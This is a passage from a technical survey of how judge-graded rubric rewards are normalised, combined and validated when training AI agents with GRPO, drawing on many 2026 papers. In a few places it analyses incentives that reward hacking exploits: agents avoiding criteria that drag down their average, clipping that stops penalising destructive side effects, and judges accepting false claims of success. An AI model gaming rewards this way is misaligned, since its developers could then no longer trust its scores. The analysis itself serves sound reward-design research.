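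The mean grade needed to pass also depends on the range used for rescaling. A pass mark of 0.5 corresponds to a mean grade of 3 under $(s-1)/4$ and 2.5 under $s/5$, so D, with a mean of 2.75, fails under the first formula and passes under the second. The range also affects how fixed rewards for special cases compare with real grades. In Qwen-AgentWorld, an unreadable verdict earns 0 and the worst real grades earn 5, but min-max rescaling of the real grades would lower that 5 to 0, the same reward as an unreadable verdict.

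### Negatively worded criteria

Many rubrics include criteria that describe something bad, such as "the agent deletes unrelated files". Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, train models to answer medical questions with rubrics of this kind. They first reverse the negative criteria so that a high score is always good. The score $m_k$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids the behaviour in a negative one. With weights $w_k$, and with $b_k$ equal to 1 for negative criteria and 0 for positive ones, the reward is

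$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k m_k - B}{P},\qquad B=\sum_k w_k b_k,\qquad P=\sum_k w_k - B$$

The offset $B$ is the credit a response gets just for avoiding every bad behaviour, and $P$ is the total weight of the positive criteria. If the invoice rubric gives a weight of 4 to "the PDF covers March", 4 to "the accountant receives it" and 2 to "the agent deletes unrelated files", then $B$ is 2 and $P$ is 8.

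| What the agent does | No offset, divided by 10 | With offset | Clipped to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task, deletes nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finishes the task, deletes files | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Achieves nothing, deletes nothing | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Achieves nothing, deletes files | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 |

The offset ensures that an agent gets no credit for doing nothing. By itself, it does not affect the advantages, because the second column of scores is an increasing linear function of the first. It matters in MetaRubric because Fan and Yoon then clip the score to the range from 0 to 1, cap it at the judge's rating of how well the evidence supports the response's claims, and multiply it by a quality factor between 0.5 and 1. Finally, they add 0.3 times the score from a separate question-answering check. Without the offset, an empty response would start from 0.2,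 and a higher quality factor could raise its reward.

The last two rows show a drawback of clipping. An agent that has failed the task scores no lower if it also deletes files, so a group of failed attempts gives it no reason to be careful. The formula in *DR Tulu* also divides by the total of the positive weights but doesn't clip the result, so it would give those two attempts different scores. Leaving scores unclipped seems better for agents that can do lasting damage.

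### Criteria that do not apply

The cancellation proof fails when attempts in the same group have different denominators. Suppose the judge marks "side effects" as not applicable to attempt D, because D never opened the mail program. D's remaining grades are 1, 2 and 3, so its mean falls from 2.75 to 2 and its rescaled score from 0.44 to 0.25, with no change in its behaviour. This also lowers the group mean, and C's advantage moves from −0.17 to +0.06, so training now mildly encourages an attempt it previously discouraged.

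If the judge drops the side-effects dimension for all four attempts, the advantages return to their original values. Every attempt had a 5 on that dimension, so the mean of the other three grades is a linear function of the mean of all four grades.

Dropping a grade $s_k$ from an average of $n$ grades changes the average by $(\bar s-s_k)/(n-1)$, so an attempt's score falls when the judge drops a grade above the average and rises when the judge drops one below it. This gives an agent a reason to avoid situations where a hard criterion applies. The process reward of Rosset and colleagues, which counts only applicable criteria, creates the same incentive. Fixing the list of applicable criteria before any attempt begins would give every attempt in the group the same denominator, but this doesn't work for conditions that depend on the agent's route, such as "if the program asks to overwrite a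 file, decline".

MetaRubric also mixes scores with different denominators. Fan and Yoon pair each medical prompt with a version that changes one fact, such as the patient's age, which can add criteria or make some inapplicable. They sample eight responses to each version, score them with that version's rubric, and standardise all sixteen scores together. If responses to one version typically earn 0.7 and responses to the other 0.5, the first eight get advantages of about +1 and the other eight about −1, even if every response is equally good for its own prompt. Ordinary GRPO avoids this because all responses in a group share the same prompt, so its difficulty cancels out. Fan and Yoon keep the pairing in all their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), so the ablations don't measure its effect.

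### Small spreads and large advantages

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages in every group the same overall size, unless all the attempts tie. Suppose the agent attempts a second task four times and gets identical grades, except that one attempt gets a 4 for efficiency instead of a 3. That attempt's mean grade is only 0.25 higher, but its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58. In the invoice group, A got only +1.18, although another attempt had exported the wrong month.

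The division scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make any sign less reliable. But it gives a group whose differences are mostly judge noise as much influence on the update as a group whose differences are real.

Li and colleagues work out how far the magnification can go. They train a model to recommend titles in reply to requests on Reddit, where several people have usually answered each request. No judge is involved. Each title on the model's list earns either 1 if anyone suggested it, or a fraction equal to the share of people who did. With 0/1 rewards and $m$ successes in a group of $G$, the standard deviation (in the version that divides by $G-1$) is

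$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{m(G-m)}{G(G-1)}}$$

When a group of eight pass/fail scores contains both outcomes, the sample standard deviation ranges from 0.354 with one success to 0.535 with four. Dividing by it can therefore magnify score differences in one group at most 1.51 times as much as in another. For even group sizes, the general bound is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, which is 2.07 for groups of 16 and 4.03 for groups of 64.

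Fractional rewards have no such protection. If 40 people answered and only one list in the group names a title that one of them suggested, that list earns 0.025 and the rest earn 0. After standardisation, it gets +2.47 and the others get −0.35, exactly as if all 40 people had suggested the title. By the proposition, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify one person's vote by a factor equal to the number of people.

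The same argument applies to a judge's grades. The mean of four grades from 1 to 5 moves in steps of one sixteenth of its range, so the division can magnify the smallest difference 16-fold. With four grades from 0 to 100, it can magnify the smallest difference 400-fold. Finer scales produce fewer ties, but they also produce more groups in which tiny differences become full-sized advantages.

Li and colleagues say that their proposition describes "a worst case, not a typical outcome", and their training results support this. In one run with fractional rewards, the model diverged, and its distance from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another model, trained with a control on list length, did about as well with fractional rewards as with 0/1 rewards; recall differed by 0.08 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Because the model and the length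 control both differed, the comparison doesn't show that magnification caused the divergence.

One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with tiny differences gets tiny advantages. But in the same experiments, this did slightly worse (by 0.58 points for fractional rewards) than dividing by the group's own standard deviation.

### Stretching scores within a group

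Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, magnify small differences on purpose. They train a model to answer questions about images. Programs check the criteria that have definite answers, and a judge grades the others 0, 0.5 or 1. Some of the programs measure how closely two texts match, and an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. Before adding up the criteria, Yu and colleagues therefore stretch each criterion's scores within the group:

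$$\tilde s_i=\ell+(u-\ell)\,\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

The lower end $\ell$ is 0 if the group's lowest score is below a threshold $\tau$, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above $\tau$, and 0.5 otherwise. When all scores are equal, each becomes $u$ if they are above the threshold and $\ell$ if they are not. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives:

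| Group | Original scores | Stretched scores |
|---|---|---|
| All above the threshold | 0.91, 0.93, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.63, 0.88, 1.00 |
| All below | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.00, 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.40, 0.91, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.86, 0.97, 1.00 |

Without the threshold, every group's scores would be stretched to run from 0 to 1, and the best of several failures would earn full credit. In the mixed group, though, a single failure pushes the scores of the three good answers close together again, which largely defeats the purpose of rescaling.

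The threshold also applies to whole groups rather than single answers, so rescaling can make a failed answer look mostly right. For example, scores of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.55 become 0, 0.80 and 1. This matters because Yu and colleagues next apply a gate to the rescaled scores. The gate sets the whole reward to 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or at least 0.5 but below 1 on two or more. Only the group's best score on a criterion becomes 1, so by these formulas, a response with original scores of 0.98 on two essential criteria earns nothing if another response has 0.99 on both.

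With a threshold of 0.5, the formula leaves grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and affects only the scores between them. The full method beat training on answer correctness alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. But the method also changed how the criteria were checked and combined, and the paper's ablation study tests the judge but not the formula, so the results don't show how much the formula contributed.

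### Standardising each dimension before summing

Stretching each criterion by its own formula also changes the weights. If a developer maps dimension $k$ by $a_k s_k + b_k$ before summing, its weight is multiplied by $a_k$. Even without any rescaling, equal weights do not give dimensions equal influence, because a dimension affects the advantages only as far as its grades vary within the group. Its covariance with the total measures its share of the total's variance:

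| | Completion | Correctness | Side effects | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the invoice grades | 1.66 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Share of variance, summing first | 54% | 36% | 0% | 10% |
| Share of variance, standardising first | 34% | 36% | 0% | 30% |

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, makes the general point that rewards with high variance can dominate the total whatever weights the designer intended. It adopts a remedy from *GDPO* (2026), which standardises each reward within the group before adding them up. In the weighted form that *Decomposer* gives,

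$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on dimension $k$. A final step normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that adding dimensions doesn't inflate the advantages. The weights have to come after the standardisation, because by the earlier proof they would cancel if a developer applied them before it. For the same reason, it no longer matters whether the judge grades one dimension from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100.

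This method keeps a distinction that ordinary GRPO loses. Suppose two attempts are scored on two pass-or-fail dimensions, and the first attempt passes both. GRPO gives the attempts advantages of +1 and −1 whether the second passes one dimension or neither. Standardising each dimension before adding the scores gives +2 and −2 if the second attempt passes neither, and +1 and −1 if it passes one. The batch step preserves this difference because it rescales both groups in the same way.

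Standardising each dimension separately also helps when scores on different dimensions are negatively correlated. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that negative covariance can shrink the standard deviation of the total and amplify noise. Suppose four attempts get 5, 4, 2 and 1 for completion and 1, 2, 4 and 4 for efficiency. The totals are 6, 6, 6 and 5, and ordinary GRPO gives the last attempt an advantage of −1.73 because its total is one point lower. Standardising each dimension before adding keeps all four sums between −0.30 and +0.33.

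Most of the published evidence that the method distinguishes more finely between attempts consists of counts. *GDPO* reports more distinct advantage values than ordinary GRPO, and *LightningRL* (2026), which trains text models for both accuracy and parallel generation, finds fewer pairs of attempts with nearly equal advantages. More distinct values are an improvement only if the distinctions are right. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that when scores are summed first, attempts with equal totals get equal advantages, and it treats this as a loss of information about trade-offs. But if a rubric's author has decided that one grade of completion is worth one grade of efficiency, attempts with equal totals should get equal advantages.

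Standardising first replaces that decision with a relative weight that changes from group to group. In the invoice group, one grade of efficiency counts as much as 3.8 grades of completion, only because the efficiency grades vary less. When scaled to the same overall size as before, the advantages become +1.41, +0.21, −0.24 and −1.38, so B, which delivered the PDF by a longer route, loses more than half of its positive advantage.

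The constant $\varepsilon$ offers little protection against this. It prevents division by zero when all attempts tie on a dimension, as they do on side effects here. But if one attempt in eight differs by one grade, the standard deviation is about 0.33, thousands of times larger than an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001. A dimension that the judge grades almost uniformly, with an occasional random slip, then gets as much weight as one that separates success from failure. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent with this normalisation. With a noisy judge, dividing each dimension by a fixed number would avoid both the dependence on raw scales and the magnified slips, though the dimensions that vary most would again have the most influence.

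## Experiments that change the scale or repeat the grading

Converting a judge's finished grades from 1–5 to 0–1 leaves the advantages unchanged. Asking the judge to grade out of 100 might change them, because it may use a 100-point scale differently from a 5-point one. Researchers test this by giving judges the same work with different grading instructions. Judges grade text or video in most of these experiments, and the work of agents in only a few.

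### The range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues had six language models grade 5,497 text items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. If a model graded each item consistently regardless of scale, its three sets of grades would match after rescaling. They nearly did for judgments of whether a statement was toxic, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95. For answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the average was 0.74, and the smallest model's correlation was only 0.48. Some of that mismatch would probably appear on a second run with the same scale, because the models sampled their grades at a temperature of 1, which allows random variation.

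Twelve graduate students and the same six models then graded 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The table gives intraclass correlations.

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the people's average | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the models' average | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Agreement between the two averages | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
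| – sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| – toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| – moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| – summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| – truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| – open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. However, the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, whose open-ended answers arguably resemble agent work more than pairs of similar sentences do.

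Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all three scales, so a grader could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore varied only the numeric range, not the number of levels, and a developer whose judge must choose between whole grades can't conclude from the results that five levels are better than ten.

The dip at 0–10 may also be partly due to the people. The models agreed with one another slightly more on that scale than on the others, while the people agreed slightly less. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, but it hardly changed among the six women. A training pipeline uses only the model's grades, so a scale that people find awkward won't necessarily harm the reward.

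Temperature had little effect on how the scales ranked. When Li and colleagues reran two of the models at four temperatures, the 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight cases and trailed the best scale by at most 0.006 in the other two. But Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across the reruns, a wider gap than the 0.048 between the best and worst scales in the main result. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. Newer judges that reason at length before grading may use the scales differently.

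### The number of levels

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of levels in the rubric from five to ten. They study chatbots that store facts about a user and then bring them up where they don't belong, for example by letting memories of the user's schooling influence an answer about health. Three judge models graded 30 samples. All three gave the same grade to 40% of the samples when the rubric had five levels, 33% when it had seven and 13% when it had ten, and the researchers chose five.

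Exact agreement is a poor basis for that choice, because it tends to fall as levels are added even if the judges' opinions stay equally close. Three judges guessing at random would all give the same grade 4% of the time with five levels and 1% with ten. The spread between judges as a share of the scale is a fairer measure, and on it five levels did only slightly better, at 0.073, compared with 0.080 for seven and 0.088 for ten. Eight levels had the widest spread, at 0.113, which suggests that much of the pattern is chance.

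Pulipaka and colleagues also compared their final judge with a human annotator on about 50 replies for each of two kinds of failure. On the five-level scale, the judge matched the annotator's exact grade 54% of the time for both kinds, and came within one grade 88% of the time for the first and 84% for the second. When they merged the grades into pass and fail, agreement rose to 79% and 78%. Merging removed more than half of the disagreements, but each remaining one was between a pass and a fail, the full range of the new scale.

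*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026) reports a result similar to the *PersistBench* comparison. The paper evaluates a forecasting system that classifies the state of the market, blends two prediction models accordingly and adjusts its own settings. The system is an agent in that it makes a chain of decisions, but no language model makes them. Three judges read records of five trading days and grade six dimensions, such as risk calibration and error recovery. In preliminary tests, a scale from 1 to 10 gave lower agreement between judges than a scale from 1 to 5 and added no diagnostic information, though the paper gives no figures for this.

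A rubric with eight dimensions had a mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, whereas the six dimensions of the final rubric ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. A four-dimension rubric grouped together failures that needed different corrections. Alpha was highest for five-day records, at 0.81, compared with 0.74 for three-day records and 0.78 for ten-day records. In the longer records, the judges' explanations tended to average over different market conditions.

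The best comparison involving language-model agents favours the finer scale. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three coding agents write programs that render educational videos. The videos covered 183 chapters across 41 courses, and each chapter took many steps of reading sources, writing scenes and fixing errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can watch video, graded the finished chapters rather than the trajectories, once on a 3-point scale and once on a 5-point one. Both scales had the third grade that Cole's proof requires, so the comparison tests what further grades add.

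Both scales ranked the agents in the same order. Gupta and Chandwani report that the confidence intervals were 38% narrower on the 5-point scale, although the intervals they list for Claude Code and Gemini CLI narrowed by only 26% and 28%. The gap between those two agents' averages rose from 0.081 to 0.086 on a range from 0 to 1. It would have shrunk if the intervals had narrowed just because the finer scale let the judge avoid extreme grades.

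The results for individual chapters are less impressive. Experts made 275 pairwise comparisons of videos and called 13.1% of them ties. The judge's scores tied in 26.9% of the comparisons on the 3-point scale and 13.8% on the 5-point scale, and its agreement with the experts rose from 46.5% to 52.0%. But experts seldom called a tie, so breaking the judge's ties at random would also have increased agreement. The 5-point scale produced 36 fewer ties and 15 more agreements. If the judge's ties were unrelated to the experts' ties, breaking 36 of them at random would have added about 11 agreements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose only from 0.073 to 0.082. More reward differences within a group are therefore weak evidence of a better training signal.

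### Anchors

The rubric's wording had a larger effect in the other half of Gupta and Chandwani's benchmark, where agents turn Figma designs into working web pages. Three judge models read transcripts of the same 92 runs and graded them with two rubrics. A language model wrote the first, which had eight dimensions and generic anchors running from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Front-end engineers wrote the second, which had four dimensions and anchors that a judge could check against the transcript, such as whether the agent set up a file of shared colours and fonts before it built any components.

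With the engineers' rubric, the average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.46 to 0.60, and the average variance between judges fell from 0.25 to 0.10. This version of kappa counts large differences between grades more heavily than small ones. Nearly all of the improvement involved Gemini, whose agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with Claude and from 0.31 to 0.52 with GPT-5.2. Agreement between Claude and GPT-5.2 barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. Checkable anchors are a plausible explanation, particularly if Gemini had been interpreting the vague anchors differently from the other judges, but the two rubrics also differed in who wrote them and how many dimensions they had.

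The judges agreed with each other but hardly agreed with a human expert. For individual runs, the kappa between their process grades and the expert's preferences between finished pages was only 0.06. Some mismatch is reasonable because the expert was judging appearance rather than working method, but the kappa for the judges' grades of the finished pages was only 0.08.

### Reading a judge's probabilities

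A judge that writes "4" gives no sign of how close it came to writing "3" or "5". If a developer can see the probability $P(v)$ that the model assigned to each grade $v$, the expected grade recovers this information:

$$s=\sum_{v=1}^{5} v\,P(v)$$

Probabilities of 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5 give a weighted average score of 4.2. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this scoring method with and without a rubric. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, graded AI-generated videos. The test used 240 single videos with human ratings and 240 pairs in which people had preferred one video. The last column below assumes that a coin toss settles every tie.

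| Rubric | Readout | Standard deviation of scores | Mean excess over human ratings | Pairs with different scores | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Written number | 0.20 | 1.10 | 58 | 60% |
| No | Probabilities | 0.26 | 0.55 | 239 | 79% |
| Yes | Written number | 0.28 | 1.00 | 76 | 58% |
| Yes | Probabilities | 0.47 | 0.77 | 240 | 75% |

The readout accounted for most of the difference. It eliminated nearly all the ties and, unlike the extra levels in the video-course experiment, usually broke them correctly. The rubric nearly doubled the spread of the probability-based scores, which Tang and colleagues count as an improvement because it gives training larger score differences. But with the rubric, accuracy on pairs was slightly lower and the scores exceeded human ratings by more. The wider spread also has no clear benefit for GRPO, because group standardisation rescales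 it anyway.

A second test supports this reading. Tang and colleagues graded 48 videos with three wordings of the same instruction. With the probability readout, the standard deviation of a video's three scores averaged 0.046 without the rubric and 0.094 with it. The noise therefore roughly doubled too, but it stayed about the same relative to the overall spread (0.18 without the rubric and 0.20 with it). Most of the increase came from a few videos whose scores varied far more with the rubric, while the median standard deviation hardly changed.

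With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rubric had the opposite effect on the spread of scores and a better effect on accuracy. The judge graded about 1,000 videos and wrote its grades as numbers. With the rubric, the standard deviation fell from 1.50 to 1.16, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.59. The spread of a judge's scores is therefore a poor guide to their quality without outside evidence of what the spread consists of.

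The probability readout also avoids grades that a program can't read. On 30 videos, Qwen's output was unusable 47% of the time when the prompt asked for one whole number and 53% of the time when it asked for one per theme. Failures on that scale would add a lot of noise to a pipeline that assigns a reward of 0 to an unreadable verdict, as Qwen-AgentWorld does. The drawback is that commercial providers often don't reveal the probabilities.

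Reading the probabilities amounts to sampling the final grade infinitely many times and averaging, so it removes the randomness of sampling that grade without repeated runs. But when a judge reasons before grading, the probabilities depend on its reasoning, and reading them reflects only the reasoning it happened to produce.

### Grading the same work again

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a judge's grading varies from run to run. The judge decides whether a written solution to a mathematics problem meets each criterion and which step of the solution the criterion concerns. It graded each of ten solutions ten times with the same prompt. Its verdicts agreed across runs at a rate of 0.983, and its choices of step at 0.997.

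The same judge matched human annotators on 89.3% of 664 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76, so it was much more repeatable than accurate. If two runs agree 98.3% of the time and every verdict is equally likely to change between runs, a single run departs from the judge's usual answer less than 1% of the time. A majority vote over many runs could then remove at most about one percentage point of the 10.7% disagreement with the annotators. The rest comes from either verdicts the judge gives consistently or human error.

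Grades can be highly repeatable with one prompt without being robust. The judge in *RewardVerse* always chose its most probable output, so repeating an identical prompt should have changed nothing, yet paraphrasing the instruction still changed the scores. Rewording the graded work can also change the grades, as it did with Zheng and colleagues' travel plans. An agent's attempts at one task also differ in wording and layout, and grading a single trajectory repeatedly can't reveal errors caused by those differences.

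*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan et al., 2026) compares disagreement between judges with variation between an agent's attempts at the same task. The agents analyse raw data from tumours and nerve tissue to reach a scientific conclusion, and a program checks the final answer. Four judge models scored 792 of the agents' trajectories for progress through decisions that any sound analysis has to get right. The standard deviation averaged 5.3 percentage points across the four judges' scores for one trajectory, and 8.7 points across separate attempts by the same agent at the same task. The 5.3-point figure describes differences between judge models, since Diks and colleagues did not base it on repeated runs of one judge.

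GRPO compares attempts by one agent at one task, so these figures allow a rough estimate of how often its advantages would have the right sign. Squaring them gives variances of about 28 and 76. If all 28 is noise in a single judge's scores and the 76 includes that noise, the remaining 48 comes from real differences between attempts and is 1.7 times the noise. With this ratio, Zheng and colleagues' formula gives a 92% chance of the correct sign for an attempt one standard deviation from the mean of a group of eight. Any differences in the judges' general strictness would make this estimate too low, because they count as noise here but cancel within a group. It would be too high if all four judges made the same mistakes, since those would count as real differences.

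The judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.93 on average, but that figure overstates how useful the scores are for training. It covers trajectories of widely varying quality from many tasks and agents. On the assumptions above, two judges' scores for attempts at the same task would correlate at only about 0.63 (48 divided by 76).

The scores were also less closely related to success than to one another. A randomly chosen successful trajectory outscored a randomly chosen failure 79% of the time, and the correlation between score and success was 0.24. Because only 6% of the trajectories succeeded, normally distributed scores would have given a correlation of only about 0.5 even if every success had outscored every failure. Diks and colleagues therefore use the scores to diagnose partial progress and keep the program's verdict as the benchmark result.

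### What averaging removes

These results fit together if we split a grade into parts. Let $y_{ijr}$ be the grade that judge $j$ gives trajectory $i$ on run $r$:

$$y_{ijr}=q_i+b_j+h_i+d_{ij}+e_{ijr}$$

Here $q_i$ is the trajectory's true quality and $b_j$ is the judge's general strictness. The term $h_i$ is an error about this trajectory that all the judges share, such as treating a false claim of success as true. The term $d_{ij}$ is the judge's own error about the trajectory that persists across runs, and $e_{ijr}$ is run-to-run noise.

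Suppose $J$ judges grade every attempt in a group $R$ times each. Their average strictness cancels when training subtracts the group mean. If the other errors are independent, the average grade has an error variance of

$$\sigma_h^2+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{JR}$$

Repeated runs reduce only the last term. Extra judges reduce the last two, and neither affects the first. With invented variances of 0.1 for the shared error, 0.2 for each judge's own error and 0.2 for run-to-run noise, the formula gives:

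| Grading | Judge calls per trajectory | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 1 | 0.50 |
| One judge, ten times | 10 | 0.32 |
| Three judges, once each | 3 | 0.23 |
| Ten judges, once each | 10 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited judges | – | 0.10 |

Three different judges did better than ten runs of one judge, with less than a third as many calls. Extra runs help most when the noise is random, and would help even less for a judge as repeatable as the one Xie and colleagues tested. If the noise of 0.5 in the invoice grades were entirely run-to-run, four runs would halve it, and the chance that B's advantage has the right sign would rise from 81% to 96%.

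Averaging scores across models improved agreement with human scores in the comparison of grading scales. On the 0–5 scale, a single model's agreement with the average human score ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.73. The average of all six models reached 0.85.

The same study contains an example of errors that averaging does not remove. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions, the six models' average had a reliability of 0.82 and the twelve people's average had 0.88. If the two averages had differed only by random noise, their correlation would have been about $\sqrt{0.82\times0.88}=0.85$, but it was 0.565. Each panel was fairly consistent, but their grades differed systematically, so adding more models like these six would have made the models' average more reliable without bringing it much closer to the people's. The figures are rough because there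 were only 25 items, and the people may have been the ones in error, since they too judged claims without reference answers.

Gupta and Joshi found that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation $\rho$, then $J$ judges are worth $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Their result therefore implies a $\rho$ of about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.3 independent judges.

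Majority voting moves each verdict towards whatever the judge usually decides about that trajectory, so it can make a biased verdict worse. If a judge wrongly passes a trajectory in 30% of runs, a majority of five runs wrongly passes it only 16% of the time. But if the judge wrongly passes it in 60% of runs, the majority does so 68% of the time.

### Averaging over dimensions

The mean of several dimensions also averages out some noise, but less reliably. If each of $K$ grades has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their mean has an error variance of

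$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)$$

The noise of 0.5 used for the invoices assumes that errors on the four dimensions are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the noise rises to 0.79, and B's chance of the right sign falls from 81% to 71%.

Averaging over dimensions can also dilute the signal, unlike averaging over repeated runs. Suppose two attempts differ by one grade on completion and are equal on the other three dimensions. Grading completion alone gives a difference of 1 with a noise of 1. Averaging the four dimensions gives a difference of 0.25 with a noise of 0.5, which halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Adding dimensions reduces noise usefully only when good attempts tend to be better on most of them.

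In the stock-forecasting study, Al Ridhawi and colleagues altered the records so that each change damaged one dimension and left the other five mechanically intact. The grade for the damaged dimension fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points, and the others fell by 0.2 to 0.5 on average. Together, these drops would lower an unweighted mean of the six grades by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.33 if only the damaged dimension's grade had fallen. Al Ridhawi and colleagues consider some of the drop in the other grades appropriate, because misreading the market does make later decisions worse. However, a judge that marks everything down after noticing one fault would produce the same pattern, and its errors on different dimensions would then be correlated.

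The outcome of a task could influence the grades for earlier work in the same way. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that writes research reports and uses a judge to grade four stages of each trajectory: planning, research, review and the final answer. One call to the judge produces all four scores, which saves money but lets the judge see the finished report while it grades the plan. The paper describes the stage scores as stable, but they could be stable even if the judge consistently overrated the plans behind polished reports. Regrading the early stages with the final answer hidden would test for this influence more directly. If the plan's score drops when the report is hidden, part of that score reflected the report, and averaging the four stage scores would count the report's quality more than once.

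## Comparisons of fixed, task-specific and evolving dimensions

The invoice rubric's four general dimensions (completion, correctness, side effects and efficiency) would suit almost any task. Keeping them fixed makes grades comparable, because a 3 for side effects refers to the same quality whether the agent was exporting invoices or editing photos, early in training or late. A developer can therefore chart the grade, set a pass mark, or notice that an update has made the agent more careless. Fixed dimensions also make it harder for the judge to invent standards to suit the trajectory it is grading. Rosset and colleagues saw this happen when one call both wrote the rubric and applied it.

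General dimensions leave out what a particular task requires. If the task is to merge two customer lists, the main risk may be duplicate entries, but a judge asked only to score "correctness" may check for them in one run and not in the next. A rubric written for the task can include an explicit check for duplicates.

Training with GRPO doesn't require the rubric to be as consistent as charting scores does. The rubric can differ between tasks or change between updates, as long as the judge scores every attempt in a group with the same one. Comparability across tasks matters more for fixed pass marks and for PPO, whose value model has to predict rewards on all tasks.

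Few experiments change only the dimensions. A new rubric often also comes with more judge calls, better anchors or a different way of combining grades, and any of these could explain a better result.

### Dimensions written for each task

*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to write five dimensions from the task description. Each has a weight and five anchors, running from "broken" at 1 through "acceptable" at 3 to "exemplary" at 5. For a hotel booking, the dimensions were search precision and form completion (25% each), error recovery and checking the confirmation (20% each), and avoiding redundant actions (10%). A program checks that the dimensions don't overlap, that the weights sum to one and that every grade has an anchor. If two attempts fail, the method uses a template for the domain.

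The judge grades every step on every dimension from 1 to 5. It also gives a confidence from 0 to 1, which is low when the step has little to do with the dimension. For dimension $j$, the default score is

$$\bar s_j=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_{k,j}\,s_{k,j}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_{k,j}$ is the grade for step $k$, $c_{k,j}$ is the confidence and $w_k$ is a weight that rises over the trajectory, so that the last step counts 1.65 times as much as the first. As printed, this formula penalises dimensions that concern only a few steps. Suppose one step in eight involves the booking confirmation, and the judge gives it a 5 with full confidence and the other steps zero confidence. With equal step weights, the dimension scores 0.63, below the lowest grade on the scale. Dividing by $\sum_k w_k c_{k,j}$ instead would give 5. Ding's argument that confidence weighting minimises variance also needs this denominator,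 because an unbiased average requires weights that sum to one.

A filter then discards trajectories that score below 2.5 on any dimension, so that high grades elsewhere can't hide one serious failure.

Ding's main comparison is between AdaRubric and GPT-4o grading the whole trajectory in a single call without a rubric. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, AdaRubric's scores correlated with expert rankings at 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. But AdaRubric makes about 40 judge calls for a typical WebArena trajectory, so the two methods differ in much more than their dimensions. An ablation on WebArena comes closer to isolating the effect of the dimensions. The last column of its results gives the success rate of a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, after training on preferences from each version.

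| Dimensions | Correlation with experts | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, the same for every task | 0.51 | 19.1% |
| Hand-written template for the domain | 0.65 | 22.4% |
| Generated, without confidence weights | 0.72 | 24.0% |
| Generated, without the dimension filter | 0.75 | 25.2% |
| Generated, full method | 0.79 | 27.8% |

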